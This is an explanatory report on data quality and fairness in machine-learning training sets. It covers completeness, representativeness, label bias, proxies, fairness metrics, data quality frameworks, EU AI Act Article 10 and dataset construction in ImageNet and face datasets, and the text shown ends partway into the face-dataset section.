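# Data Quality in AI Training Sets: Completeness, Representativeness and Historical Prejudice

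## Training data, groups and measures of unfairness

A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a spam filter the examples are emails, for a diagnostic system they may be X-rays, and for a language model they are passages of text, mostly from the web. An algorithm, not a person, derives the model's rules from the examples, so faults in the examples tend to become faults in the model, and some of those faults affect particular groups of people. Researchers on data quality in AI study which faults matter, how to measure them, and how they affect people whose loans, diagnoses or job applications depend on the model.

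Most of this research concerns supervised learning, in which each example has features and a label. The features are the information the model may use, such as a loan applicant's income or the pixels of an image. The label is the answer attached to the example, such as "repaid" or "did not repay". *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes training as a procedure that takes these pairs and returns a classifier, a rule that predicts the label from the features. The rule usually computes a score and then applies a cutoff.

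The target population is the people or cases that the finished model will be used on. Textbook theory assumes that the training examples are drawn at random from this population. The book's *Introduction* calls this a simplification that may be unachievable in practice, since populations change over time and datasets come from wherever data were easy to get.

A model can do well on its training examples by fitting chance patterns in them, so developers evaluate it on a test set of examples held back from training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a common split for most of its datasets: 80% for training, 10% for validation (choices made during development) and 10% for testing. A random split protects against overfitting but little else, since any systematic error in the records will also be present in the test set.

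### An invented lender

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past applicants, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. For simplicity, assume that the lender gave all of them a loan, so every record has an outcome, and that future applicants will resemble past ones. In each group 60% repaid, which is 5,400 people in A and 600 in B. Although the groups repay at the same rate, a model trained on these records can treat them very differently.

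Suppose first that the income field is blank for 400 of the 1,000 applicants from B, perhaps because many of them work for cash, and hardly ever blank for A. If blanks are equally common among good and bad payers, 240 of those 400 would repay and 160 would not. If income is the only feature that separates the two, the model must treat all 400 the same way. If it refuses them, it approves at most 360 of the group's 600 good payers, even if it judges the rest of B perfectly. If it accepts them, the lender makes 160 bad loans. The data lack completeness, which is the extent to which the values, records, variables and outcomes that a task needs are present.

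Even if every income is recorded, B may still be scarce in the data. Scarcity does no harm if the same signs predict repayment in both groups; in that case, as *Classification* points out, more data from one group helps both equally. It can do harm when the signs differ. If 900 applicants from A and 100 from B have moved house often, and 30% of these movers repay in A but 80% in B, then 350 of the 1,000 movers in the pooled data repay, or 35%. A model that minimizes errors predicts repayment only when its probability, given the features, exceeds one half, so it rejects every mover, including 80 good payers from B. This can happen even when the lender's data exactly match the applicant pool. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes a sample that has the population's proportions (reflection) from one that includes its variety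 (coverage).

The last fault is label bias, in which labels are systematically wrong to one group's disadvantage. Past loan officers recorded 120 of B's 600 good payers as bad, perhaps because they counted one late instalment as a default when the borrower came from B. This lowers B's recorded repayment rate to 48%. A model using only group membership and the same one-half rule would approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B.

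A model can reproduce prejudice without any fault in the learning process, because training rewards agreement with the recorded label, whether a borrower's conduct or a loan officer's prejudice produced it. Ceccon and colleagues call labels the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. The *Introduction* compares two patterns that a dataset might contain, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink. The first is knowledge and the second is a stereotype, but that distinction depends on social norms and moral judgment, and a learning algorithm has no general way to make it.

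### Measuring the difference

Suppose the lender trains a model on faulty records and then tries it on 10,000 new applicants in the same proportions, whose true outcomes it somehow knows. The results are these:

| | A, would repay | A, would not | B, would repay | B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 4,860 | 360 | 300 | 40 |
| Refused | 540 | 3,240 | 300 | 360 |
| Total | 5,400 | 3,600 | 600 | 400 |

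The model is right about 8,760 people, an accuracy of 87.6%. Its accuracy is 90% for A but only 66% for B, so it is wrong about roughly a third of B's applicants. The overall error rate is a weighted average, 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 34% = 12.4%, in which B's error rate has a weight of only one tenth. The lender could refuse every applicant from B and still report 85% accuracy. This is why the *Introduction* warns that a "5% error" figure may hide terrible performance on a minority, and recommends reporting accuracy by group.

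Researchers have proposed dozens of finer measures of unfairness. Ceccon and colleagues use three, each equal to the advantaged group's figure minus that of the disadvantaged group, B, so a positive number means B fares worse.

The difference in approval rates is P(approved | A) − P(approved | B). The lender approves 5,220 of 9,000 applicants from A (58%) and 340 of 1,000 from B (34%), a difference of 24 percentage points. A model satisfies demographic parity if this difference is zero.

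The true positive rate gap compares approval rates only among people who would repay: P(approved | A, would repay) − P(approved | B, would repay). The model approves 90% of A's good payers and 50% of B's, a gap of 40 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a gap of zero "equal opportunity" and illustrates it with loans, where people who pay back should have an equal chance of getting one. The definition places no requirement on how the model treats people who will default.

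Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of non-payers the model correctly refuses. It is 90% for A and (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70% for B, a difference of 20 points. Du and colleagues (2019) introduced this comparison between groups in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, using plain accuracy, and called it predictive quality parity. Ceccon and colleagues used balanced accuracy instead because many datasets have far more of one label than the other. On such datasets, a model that always predicts the more common label has high plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is always 50%.

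(In this example "positive" means "would repay". Credit modellers often call default the positive class, which swaps the meaning of every one of these rates. It is a frequent source of confusion.)

It helps to use more than one measure of unfairness because each is easy to satisfy with a bad policy. Suppose the lender keeps its careful model for A and approves a random 58% of B. The difference in approval rates drops to zero, but only 58% of B's good payers now get a loan, compared with 90% of A's. Of the 580 people approved in B, 232 (40%) will default, compared with 7% in A. *Classification* describes the same thing in hiring, where careless selection from one group leaves that group with a bad track record. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without malice, when there is little or no training data for the group. The true positive rate gap reveals the problem with random approval,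 but not the problem with approving everybody in B, which gives loans to all of B's good payers and all 400 of its bad ones. Balanced accuracy does reveal that problem, because it drops to 50% in B. However, it can be equal for two groups even if the model often refuses good payers in one and often approves bad payers in the other.

In the example, a perfect model scores zero on all three measures only because both groups repay at the same rate. If 40% of B repaid instead of 60%, a perfect model would approve the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it would rule out this perfectly accurate model. One reply is that the 40% may itself result from past injustice, which we can't determine from the calculation alone.

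One such disagreement arose in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a score that judges in Broward County, Florida, use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, recomputes the figures. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the score had rated 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white ones as medium or high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated medium or high risk were later rearrested (65.0% and 59.5%). Both calculations were correct. The two groups have different rearrest rates (52% and 39%), and when those rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally make errors at unequal rates.

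A more serious limit comes from the labels. Suppose the officers who marked down 120 good payers also labelled the test set. A model that reproduced their records perfectly would score 100% accuracy, with no gap between the groups in true positive rate or balanced accuracy. Yet it would refuse one in five of B's good payers and none of A's. Only the approval rates, 60% for A and 48% for B, would show a difference, because they are calculated without the labels.

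Measurements on small groups are also noisy. If the lender sets aside a tenth of its original records as a test set, it gets about 100 applicants from B, of whom 60 would repay. A true positive rate of 50% estimated from 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination in certain decisions, such as race, sex, religion or disability. The list varies by statute. Researchers mostly agree that deleting the attribute from the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not prevent discrimination, because other features carry the same information. A feature or combination of features that reveals a protected attribute is called a proxy. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending in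 *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a study that accurately predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friendships.

Suppose the lender deletes the group column but keeps the officers' mislabelled records, and the city is segregated, with 900 of the 1,000 people in B living in the eastern district alongside 100 from A. The recorded repayment rate is 48% for B and 60% for A, so 492 of the 1,000 easterners, or 49.2%, are recorded as good payers. In the west the figure is 59.9%. A model whose only feature is the district therefore refuses everyone in the east and approves everyone in the west. It approves 99% of A and 10% of B, even though it never receives anyone's group.

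Features that each reveal less than that district can still predict the attribute when combined. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, where each site visited correlates only slightly with gender but many sites together predict it well. When the other features determine the attribute closely enough, a model trained without it learns essentially the same function as a model trained with it.

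In a simulation in the Stanford text, a model that received the protected attribute produced a gap of 0.105 between the groups' average predictions, and a model without it produced a gap of 0.147. Deleting the attribute cannot have caused the whole increase, because the second model had also lost the variable for true repayment ability and had only the proxy left. A rough calculation from the simulation's formulas suggests that the gap would have shrunk to about 0.04 if the model had kept repayment ability. It is safer to conclude that a proxy restores part of what deletion removed, and does more damage when better information is missing.

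The degree to which other features reveal a protected attribute varies widely between datasets. The usual test is to train a second model to predict the attribute from all the other features and report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ceccon and colleagues obtained 0.68 for race in a set of US employment data and 0.69 in the COMPAS data, 0.93 for gender in an income dataset, and 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) reached at most 0.65 for gender on 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, and their AUC was higher with age and marital status included than with financial features alone. They treat this as proof of hidden discrimination, which seems too strong, because their credit models showed almost no difference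 between men and women on the standard measures. A proxy lets a model treat groups differently, but whether the model does so depends largely on the labels.

A lender cannot simply delete the proxies too, because many of them are relevant to the decision. The *Introduction* gives the example of hiring programmers, where how long someone has been programming is some evidence of their skill but also reflects who got encouragement to start young.

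American law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment (deciding by a protected attribute or a stand-in for it) and disparate impact (a neutral-looking procedure with unequal results). For lending, disparate impact is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its equal-credit regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under the new official commentary, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reproduces in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, neutral criteria break the Act only where they function as proxies by design or intent. Two organisations sued over the change on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, which published both accounts, represents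 them.

Deleting the group column also removes the information about group membership that all three measures of unfairness require. Sharma notes that lenders rarely have this information and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, which can bias the measured gaps.

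## Quality criteria in research, standards and law

A lender that wants to check its 10,000 records before training a model on them can use published lists of data quality dimensions, which are criteria such as accuracy or completeness. Researchers, trade groups and standards bodies have published these lists since the 1990s. The early lists mostly addressed company databases, where the usual complaint was a wrong address or a duplicate customer. Who was missing from the database got much less attention, and the lists that machine-learning developers use today still differ in where they place this problem.

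### Four lists and how their authors made them

Most later lists of data quality criteria build on Richard Wang and Diane Strong's *Beyond Accuracy* (1996). Wang and Strong borrowed a method from marketing and asked people who use data what they wanted from it. In a first survey, 25 people working in industry and 112 MBA students with work experience named 179 attributes that came to mind when they thought of data quality. Wang and Strong then sent a shortened list to 1,500 MBA alumni, and 355 returned usable ratings of how important each attribute was. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to rate alike, reduced the attributes to twenty dimensions. After a sorting exercise, they kept fifteen.

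Four of the fifteen describe the data themselves: believability, accuracy, objectivity and reputation. Relevancy, value added, timeliness, completeness and an appropriate amount of data depend on the task. Another four (interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation and concise representation) concern the form of the data, and accessibility and access security concern obtaining them. The whole list is based on fitness for use, so the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The lender's records might be fine for sending statements but useless for predicting who in group B will repay.

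A survey like this shows what data users care about. The respondents were business students and graduates thinking about data they worked with, so applicants missing from a database had no say. When Wang and Strong cut their twenty dimensions to fifteen, they dropped "variety of data and data sources", which was probably the survey's closest equivalent to representativeness.

Companies wanted a shorter list, and in 2013 a working group of DAMA UK, the British branch of an association of data managers, proposed six "primary" dimensions: completeness, uniqueness, timeliness, validity, accuracy and consistency. Many commercial data quality tools use this list or one very close to it. It is attractive because a program can check most of it from the table alone, by counting blanks, duplicates and values in the wrong format. Accuracy is the exception, because someone has to compare the entries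 with the world. But the lender could delete every applicant from B and still do well on all six dimensions, since none of them requires comparing the table with the population.

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2, published in 2024, contains the measures. It extends the general list of characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012 (2008) with others that matter for training a model, including relevance, balance, diversity and representativeness. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality and leaves detailed methods and metrics to the user, according to the scope statement in Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* describes Part 4 as a process framework that includes guidance on organising the labelling of training data.

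METRIC, a framework for medical training data from a group at Germany's national metrology institute and its partners, is the most systematic of the four lists. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) searched two databases and the reference lists of the papers they found. Of 2,362 studies, 62 met their criteria. They extracted every term these studies used for an aspect of data quality, 383 in all, often with conflicting definitions or none. They grouped the terms by meaning into fifteen dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency.

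Schwabe and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the literature they reviewed. The machine-learning papers mostly varied one or two things that are easy to manipulate, such as the amount of data, the share of missing values or the number of wrong labels, and measured predictive performance. Few examined the effect on fairness. Several of the older frameworks for health records left out representativeness because they were designed to assess whether one patient's record was good enough to treat that patient.

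| List | Completeness | Representativeness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Strong, 1996 | Enough breadth, depth and scope for the task | No dimension of its own | Only as "objectivity", meaning impartial data |
| DAMA UK, 2013 | Share of the expected data that is present | Left out | Left out |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2, 2024 | Presence of values, features, records and labels | A characteristic of its own, next to balance and diversity | No characteristic of its own; a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers treatment of unwanted bias |
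| METRIC, 2024 | Ratio of missing to total values | A whole cluster: variety, depth of data, balance of the target classes | Only in the technical sense of systematic measurement error; wrong labels appear as "noisy labels" |

"Completeness" changes its meaning from row to row. For Wang and Strong it was a broad judgment about whether the data contain what the task needs. In METRIC it is a count of empty cells. When Schwabe and colleagues sorted the older terms into their own scheme, they did not put Wang and Strong's completeness under completeness at all. They filed it under variety in demographics, coverage and feature importance. So when a supplier advertises a dataset as 99% complete, a buyer needs to ask which kind of completeness that is. The narrow kind is much easier to compute, which may be why it has become so common. ("Coverage" also has a special meaning in METRIC, where it asks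 whether each subgroup is itself varied enough, for example whether every age group includes patients with every diagnosis.)

None of the four lists has a dimension for historical prejudice. DAMA UK omits bias, and the others either treat it as a matter of impartiality or measurement error or refer to another document. Suppose a loan officer has recorded a good payer from B as a defaulter. The entry is present, valid, recent and unique, and it is consistent with how the same officer treated other people from B. It is inaccurate, but the lender can discover that only if it has another record of who paid. METRIC's discussion of noisy labels comes closest to covering this error, but it is mainly about disagreement among experts, which would not reveal a prejudice that the officers share.

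There is a reasonable case for leaving bias off a list like this. Bias against a group can come from missing values, too few examples, wrong labels or a model's design, so a separate "bias" entry would count some faults twice. Schwabe and colleagues take roughly this view, since they present their dimensions as a way to find the causes of unfairness. This works as long as the list covers every cause, but a label that measures the wrong thing is also a cause, and it is hard to place on any of these lists.

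### From dimensions to measurements

A list of dimensions can help a developer think about data quality, but it doesn't provide metrics to calculate. According to *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), formal evaluations of datasets are rare in medical AI, and developers often infer data quality from model performance. That inference is weak because a good model architecture can hide bad data, a poor one can make good data look bad, and the test set may share the training set's faults, as the lender's did. Adding rare cases and a more varied population can also lower overall performance while making the system more useful in a clinic.

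*Metric Hub*, the follow-up to METRIC, reorganises the framework into 26 dimensions, mainly by promoting former subdimensions, and provides 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions suited to calculation. Each metric has a card with its formula, range and known pitfalls. Decision trees help users choose between metrics, since many need information that a given dataset doesn't have. The 2024 version listed "variety in demographics" separately, but the new version merges it with variety of data sources into "variety", which is a small loss for the subject of fairness.

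Becker and colleagues tested the library on PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,837 ECG heart recordings from 18,885 patients. They computed 16 metrics on the full dataset and on three deliberately degraded subsets. One subset contained only the 4,048 recordings from a single type of device. A model trained on it might fail on recordings from other devices, yet measurement completeness was 100% for both this subset and the full dataset.

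The metric that did react was the Hill number, which can be read as the effective number of equally common categories. For devices it fell from 5.59 to 1.00. In another subset, with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the Hill number for sex was 1.47, compared with 2.00 in the full data. These figures fit the version of the formula that squares each category's share p, adds the squares and takes the inverse:

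Hill number = 1 / Σp² = 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47

For the lender, with 90% of its applicants from A and 10% from B, the Hill number is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22. This doesn't prove a fault, because the lender's applicant pool has the same proportions. The Hill number is highest for an even split, whether or not the population is evenly split, so it doesn't measure reflection. It is also a poor guide to coverage, because it depends only on shares and would be the same for 10 applicants from B among 100 as for 1,000 among 10,000. It includes only recorded categories, so it would still be 1.22 if the lender had no applicants from some third group.

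Some other results show how easily a correct number can mislead. The ages in PTB-XL have a range of 298 years because the dataset's creators replaced the ages of the very old with 300 to protect their privacy, so the range is not evidence of a varied set of patients. Only 37% of the metadata were complete, but this figure covers 26 columns of very different kinds, many of which might not matter for the task. The subset from a single device had noisier signals than the full dataset, but its patients were also older and its diagnoses less balanced, so the device may not be the cause of the noise.

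The row for noisy labels is blank because the library could not measure label noise in PTB-XL, a large and well-documented public dataset. Measuring it requires at least two people to have labelled the same recording, and most recordings had only one annotator. Single labels are surely common outside medicine too. For example, a bank doesn't usually ask a second officer to decide independently whether a customer has defaulted.

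### Why a single score misleads

A weighted average of quality scores lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another, even when the low score reflects a fault that other strengths can't make up for. Averaging is still the obvious way to give managers and auditors the single number they would like, and Becker and colleagues mention scoring each dimension from 0 to 100 and taking a weighted average as one option for the future.

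Suppose for simplicity that the lender's records have 400 blank incomes in B and none in A, so the income field is 96% complete. Assume that this is the completeness score and that the other five industry dimensions score 98 each. The lender then deletes everyone in B from the records.

| Scoring method | All 10,000 records | After deleting group B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness alone | 96 | 100 |
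| Average of the six industry dimensions | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| The six plus representativeness, scored 0 if a group is missing | 98.0 | 84.3 |
| The six plus representativeness, scored as the share of applicants whose group is in the data | 98.0 | 97.1 |

Removing a tenth of the applicants raises the dataset's score on the industry list, because it also removes the missing values. A data team whose bonus depended on the score would have a reason to do this. Adding representativeness as a seventh dimension helps less than one might expect, because even a dataset that scores zero on representativeness still gets 84 overall, which most people would consider a decent mark. If the team measures representativeness as the share of applicants whose group appears in the data, which sounds sensible, the score is 97.

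Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Even if representativeness were scored at zero, it would need more than 28% of the total weight to bring the dataset without B below a pass mark of 70. Whoever sets that weight is judging how much an absent group matters compared with, say, duplicate records.

A better rule is to set a minimum for each important dimension and reject a dataset that misses any of them. Schwabe and colleagues suggest that some dimensions might rule a dataset out for a given task, and Becker and colleagues describe a traffic-light scheme with a threshold for each metric. But there are no agreed thresholds yet, and Becker and colleagues doubt that fixed ones for all uses will ever exist, because the same shortfall does more damage in some applications than in others. Without agreed thresholds, a developer who sets minimums has to justify each one, which is more work than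 reporting an average but lets others see the judgment behind it.

The order in which to assess the dimensions is also a matter of judgment at present. Schwabe and colleagues recommend starting with six: the three in the representativeness cluster, the usefulness of the features, the consistency of subgroups, and human error, which includes wrong labels. Completeness in the narrow sense is not among them. They call this selection an estimate and say that how much each dimension affects a model still has to be measured.

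### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Some of these criteria are now law in the European Union but do not yet apply. The AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and individual credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU amended Article 10, which covers the data for these systems, in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the consolidated text as of 27 July.

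Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and test sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible ...". The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must judge these properties against the system's intended purpose, which makes Wang and Strong's fitness for use a legal requirement. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A provider may combine several datasets to meet these requirements, so one dataset may lack a group if another fills the gap. Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the place and setting in which the system will operate.

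An early worry about this kind of rule was that no real dataset is complete or free of errors. The phrase "to the best extent possible" addresses this, and on a natural reading it applies only to errors and completeness. Representativeness has its own qualifier, "sufficiently", which reads more like a minimum than a promise to try. If that reading is right, a lender could excuse some blank income fields by showing that it had done what it could, but could not excuse the absence of B in the same way. No court has ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

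Bias is missing from paragraph 3. It appears in paragraph 2, which lists the practices that a provider must have for managing its data, and several of these bear directly on the lender's faults:

- Point (d) covers the assumptions that the provider makes about what the data measure and represent. The lender would have to write down that it takes "recorded as repaid" to mean "repaid", and someone might then ask who did the recording.
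- Points (f) and (g) require the provider to examine the data for possible biases and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This covers biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.
- Point (h) requires it to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and how to deal with them.

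Point (f) applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A lender, for example, can only learn whether people repay by giving them a loan. If its model refuses most of B this year, next year's records will contain few repayments from B.

Unlike the lists in the table above, this text requires developers to question the labels as well as count them. However, it does so through a duty to examine, which is easier to satisfy on paper than a requirement that the data have a property outsiders can measure. Its scope is also limited, because the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which covers the large language models behind chatbots, has no counterpart to paragraph 3.

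These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postpones them because standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the text adopted on 16 June became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

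A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid Article 10 for as long as the model is in use.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

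European data protection law restricts the information about group membership that a provider needs to look for bias. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among its "special categories" of personal data, which companies may process only on narrow grounds. The problem is less severe for sex and age, which are not special categories. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analysed the original solution, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions.

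The amending act deletes Article 10(5) and puts the rule in a new Article 4a, with a wider reach. Paragraph 1 carries over the old permission for providers of high-risk systems, to the extent strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- there are technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security such as pseudonymisation;
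- only authorised people have access, under documented controls;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner;
- its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Paragraph 2, which is new, extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers of high-risk systems (a deployer is an organisation that uses a system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model). The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that bias can come from what a deployer does, and from tools outside the high-risk category. Paragraph 2 does not require anyone to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems have that duty under Article 10.

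The move also lets providers use Article 4a to prepare before Article 10 starts to apply, because Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies. A European lender has had this option since 27 July 2026, sixteen months before it must examine its data for bias.

This option is not easy to use. The first condition requires the lender to show that estimating ethnicity from surnames or using synthetic records would not work, which may be hard without the real data for comparison. The ban on access by other parties seems to make an outside audit of the raw data difficult. A lender that corrects its model and deletes the data, as required, will need to collect them again to check whether the problem has returned.

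### What "sufficiently representative" leaves open

The Act does not define "sufficiently representative", which leaves at least four questions for others to settle. It doesn't specify whether the data should match the population's proportions (reflection) or include enough people from every group (coverage), and these aims can conflict for a small group. It also doesn't specify which groups count, or whether a provider has to check combinations such as older women from B. It sets no numerical threshold. A provider may combine datasets, but it isn't clear how compatible they must be if, for example, A's records come from a bank and B's from a debt collector.

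The amount of test data the lender needs depends heavily on the missing number. Its test set had 60 good payers from B, which gave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on their true positive rate. If a regulator wanted a margin of 5 points, the lender would need about 385 good payers from B, or 640 applicants from B at a repayment rate of 60%. For a margin of 10 points, 160 applicants would be enough. Both margins are defensible readings of "sufficiently". A random tenth of the lender's records meets neither, even though it mirrors the applicants almost perfectly.

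The EU planned for standards to fill in such details. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on the Act, points out that much of the technical content of Article 10 is left to standard-setting. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for this work through their joint committee on AI. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The committee's definition of representativeness would then matter more in practice than the wording of the Act.

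Two of its drafts are relevant. One, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. It is meant to define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, the four properties in paragraph 3, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards institute DIN. The other, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. That wording is a little worrying, since a lender's specification might not mention B.

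Progress on both drafts has been slow. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) describes their state in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group that is writing them. The dataset draft had chapters on planning, raw data, annotations, release and maintenance, and the bias draft had one on how to assess bias in datasets. The heading for measures of bias had the words "help welcomed" next to it. The group was not trying to standardise the old Article 10(5), partly because it was a permission and not a requirement, and partly because nobody knew how to turn phrases like "strictly necessary" into a standard. The slides end with an appeal for more members and papers.

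In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. So an objection to how a draft measures representativeness might have no effect until after the first version is published. The faster procedure does not address the shortage of technical expertise, which Commission officials gave as the main reason for the delays, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

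Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists both drafts as still under development in July 2026. By then the committee had published EN 18286, on quality management systems, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its procedures, so a lender could follow it fully and still have to decide for itself how many applicants from B are enough.

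Rules elsewhere are no more exact. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, datasets should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, in a sample of adequate size. This is more specific than Article 10 about which patient characteristics matter, but the principles are not legally binding, and they leave "adequate" as undefined as "sufficiently" is in Article 10. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI direct providers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and to prevent discrimination when selecting them. The measures cover language models, which Article 10 does not, but they set no measure of diversity.

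## Choices made when a dataset is built

Because the rules leave so much open, the people who build a dataset decide for themselves what is enough. They also make many decisions that no rule mentions. They choose a task, a source, a set of categories and the annotators who label the data. They write the annotators' instructions, settle disagreements and decide what to release. Someone who later downloads the data usually sees only the result.

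### The task and the source

The choice of task determines what a label can mean. In health care, for example, a developer who wants to find the sickest patients may train a model to predict patients' costs instead. ImageNet, the image collection that helped drive the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, had the unusually broad task of illustrating the nouns of English. Its creators took the nouns from WordNet, a twentieth-century database that groups words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table".

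The full ImageNet collection has 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts. Most research uses only 1,000 of these concepts, and three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review co-written by two of ImageNet's creators, reports that the full collection has 2,832 categories for people. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, so it included "philanthropist" without anyone having to argue that a computer should learn to recognise one from a photograph.

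For the source, ImageNet's creators turned to search engines, using several of them and translating the search terms into other languages. Only about 10% of the results were right, so they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to click on the images that matched each concept. The workers could choose only from what the search engines had returned, which tended to be the most distinctive pictures. It is often impossible to tell from a photograph whether someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume. Similarly, ImageNet's mothers are mostly women holding children, and its beekeepers are mostly near bees. (Developers of language models also take most of their data from the web, and use quality filters to decide which documents to keep.)

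Ten years after ImageNet was built, Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students in their department review its 2,832 categories for people. The students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, either because the word was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or because it might offend when applied to someone, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Yang and colleagues announced that they would remove all 600,040 images in these categories. They then asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought an image to mind. Only 158, about 6% of the original 2,832, averaged 4 or more, and Yang and colleagues advised against training models on the rest.

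The review also required judgment calls. The students treated "theist" as sensitive but "irreligionist" as safe. Yang and colleagues chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at the results. Although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other female person, "daughter" scored a perfect 5, perhaps because many workers could picture their own daughter or sister.

Testing a model's accuracy would not have exposed most of these problems. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, and it was only somewhat more accurate on those that were easy to picture (63.8%) than on the others (53.0%). It was right 89% of the time on "ancient", which in WordNet means a person who lived in ancient times, but many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artefacts and no people.

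### Racial categories in face datasets

To test whether a face recognition system works equally well for everyone, developers need to sort faces into groups. Four public datasets (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW) offer the same four racial categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Annotators of face datasets usually assign such categories by looking at the photograph, without asking the person in it.

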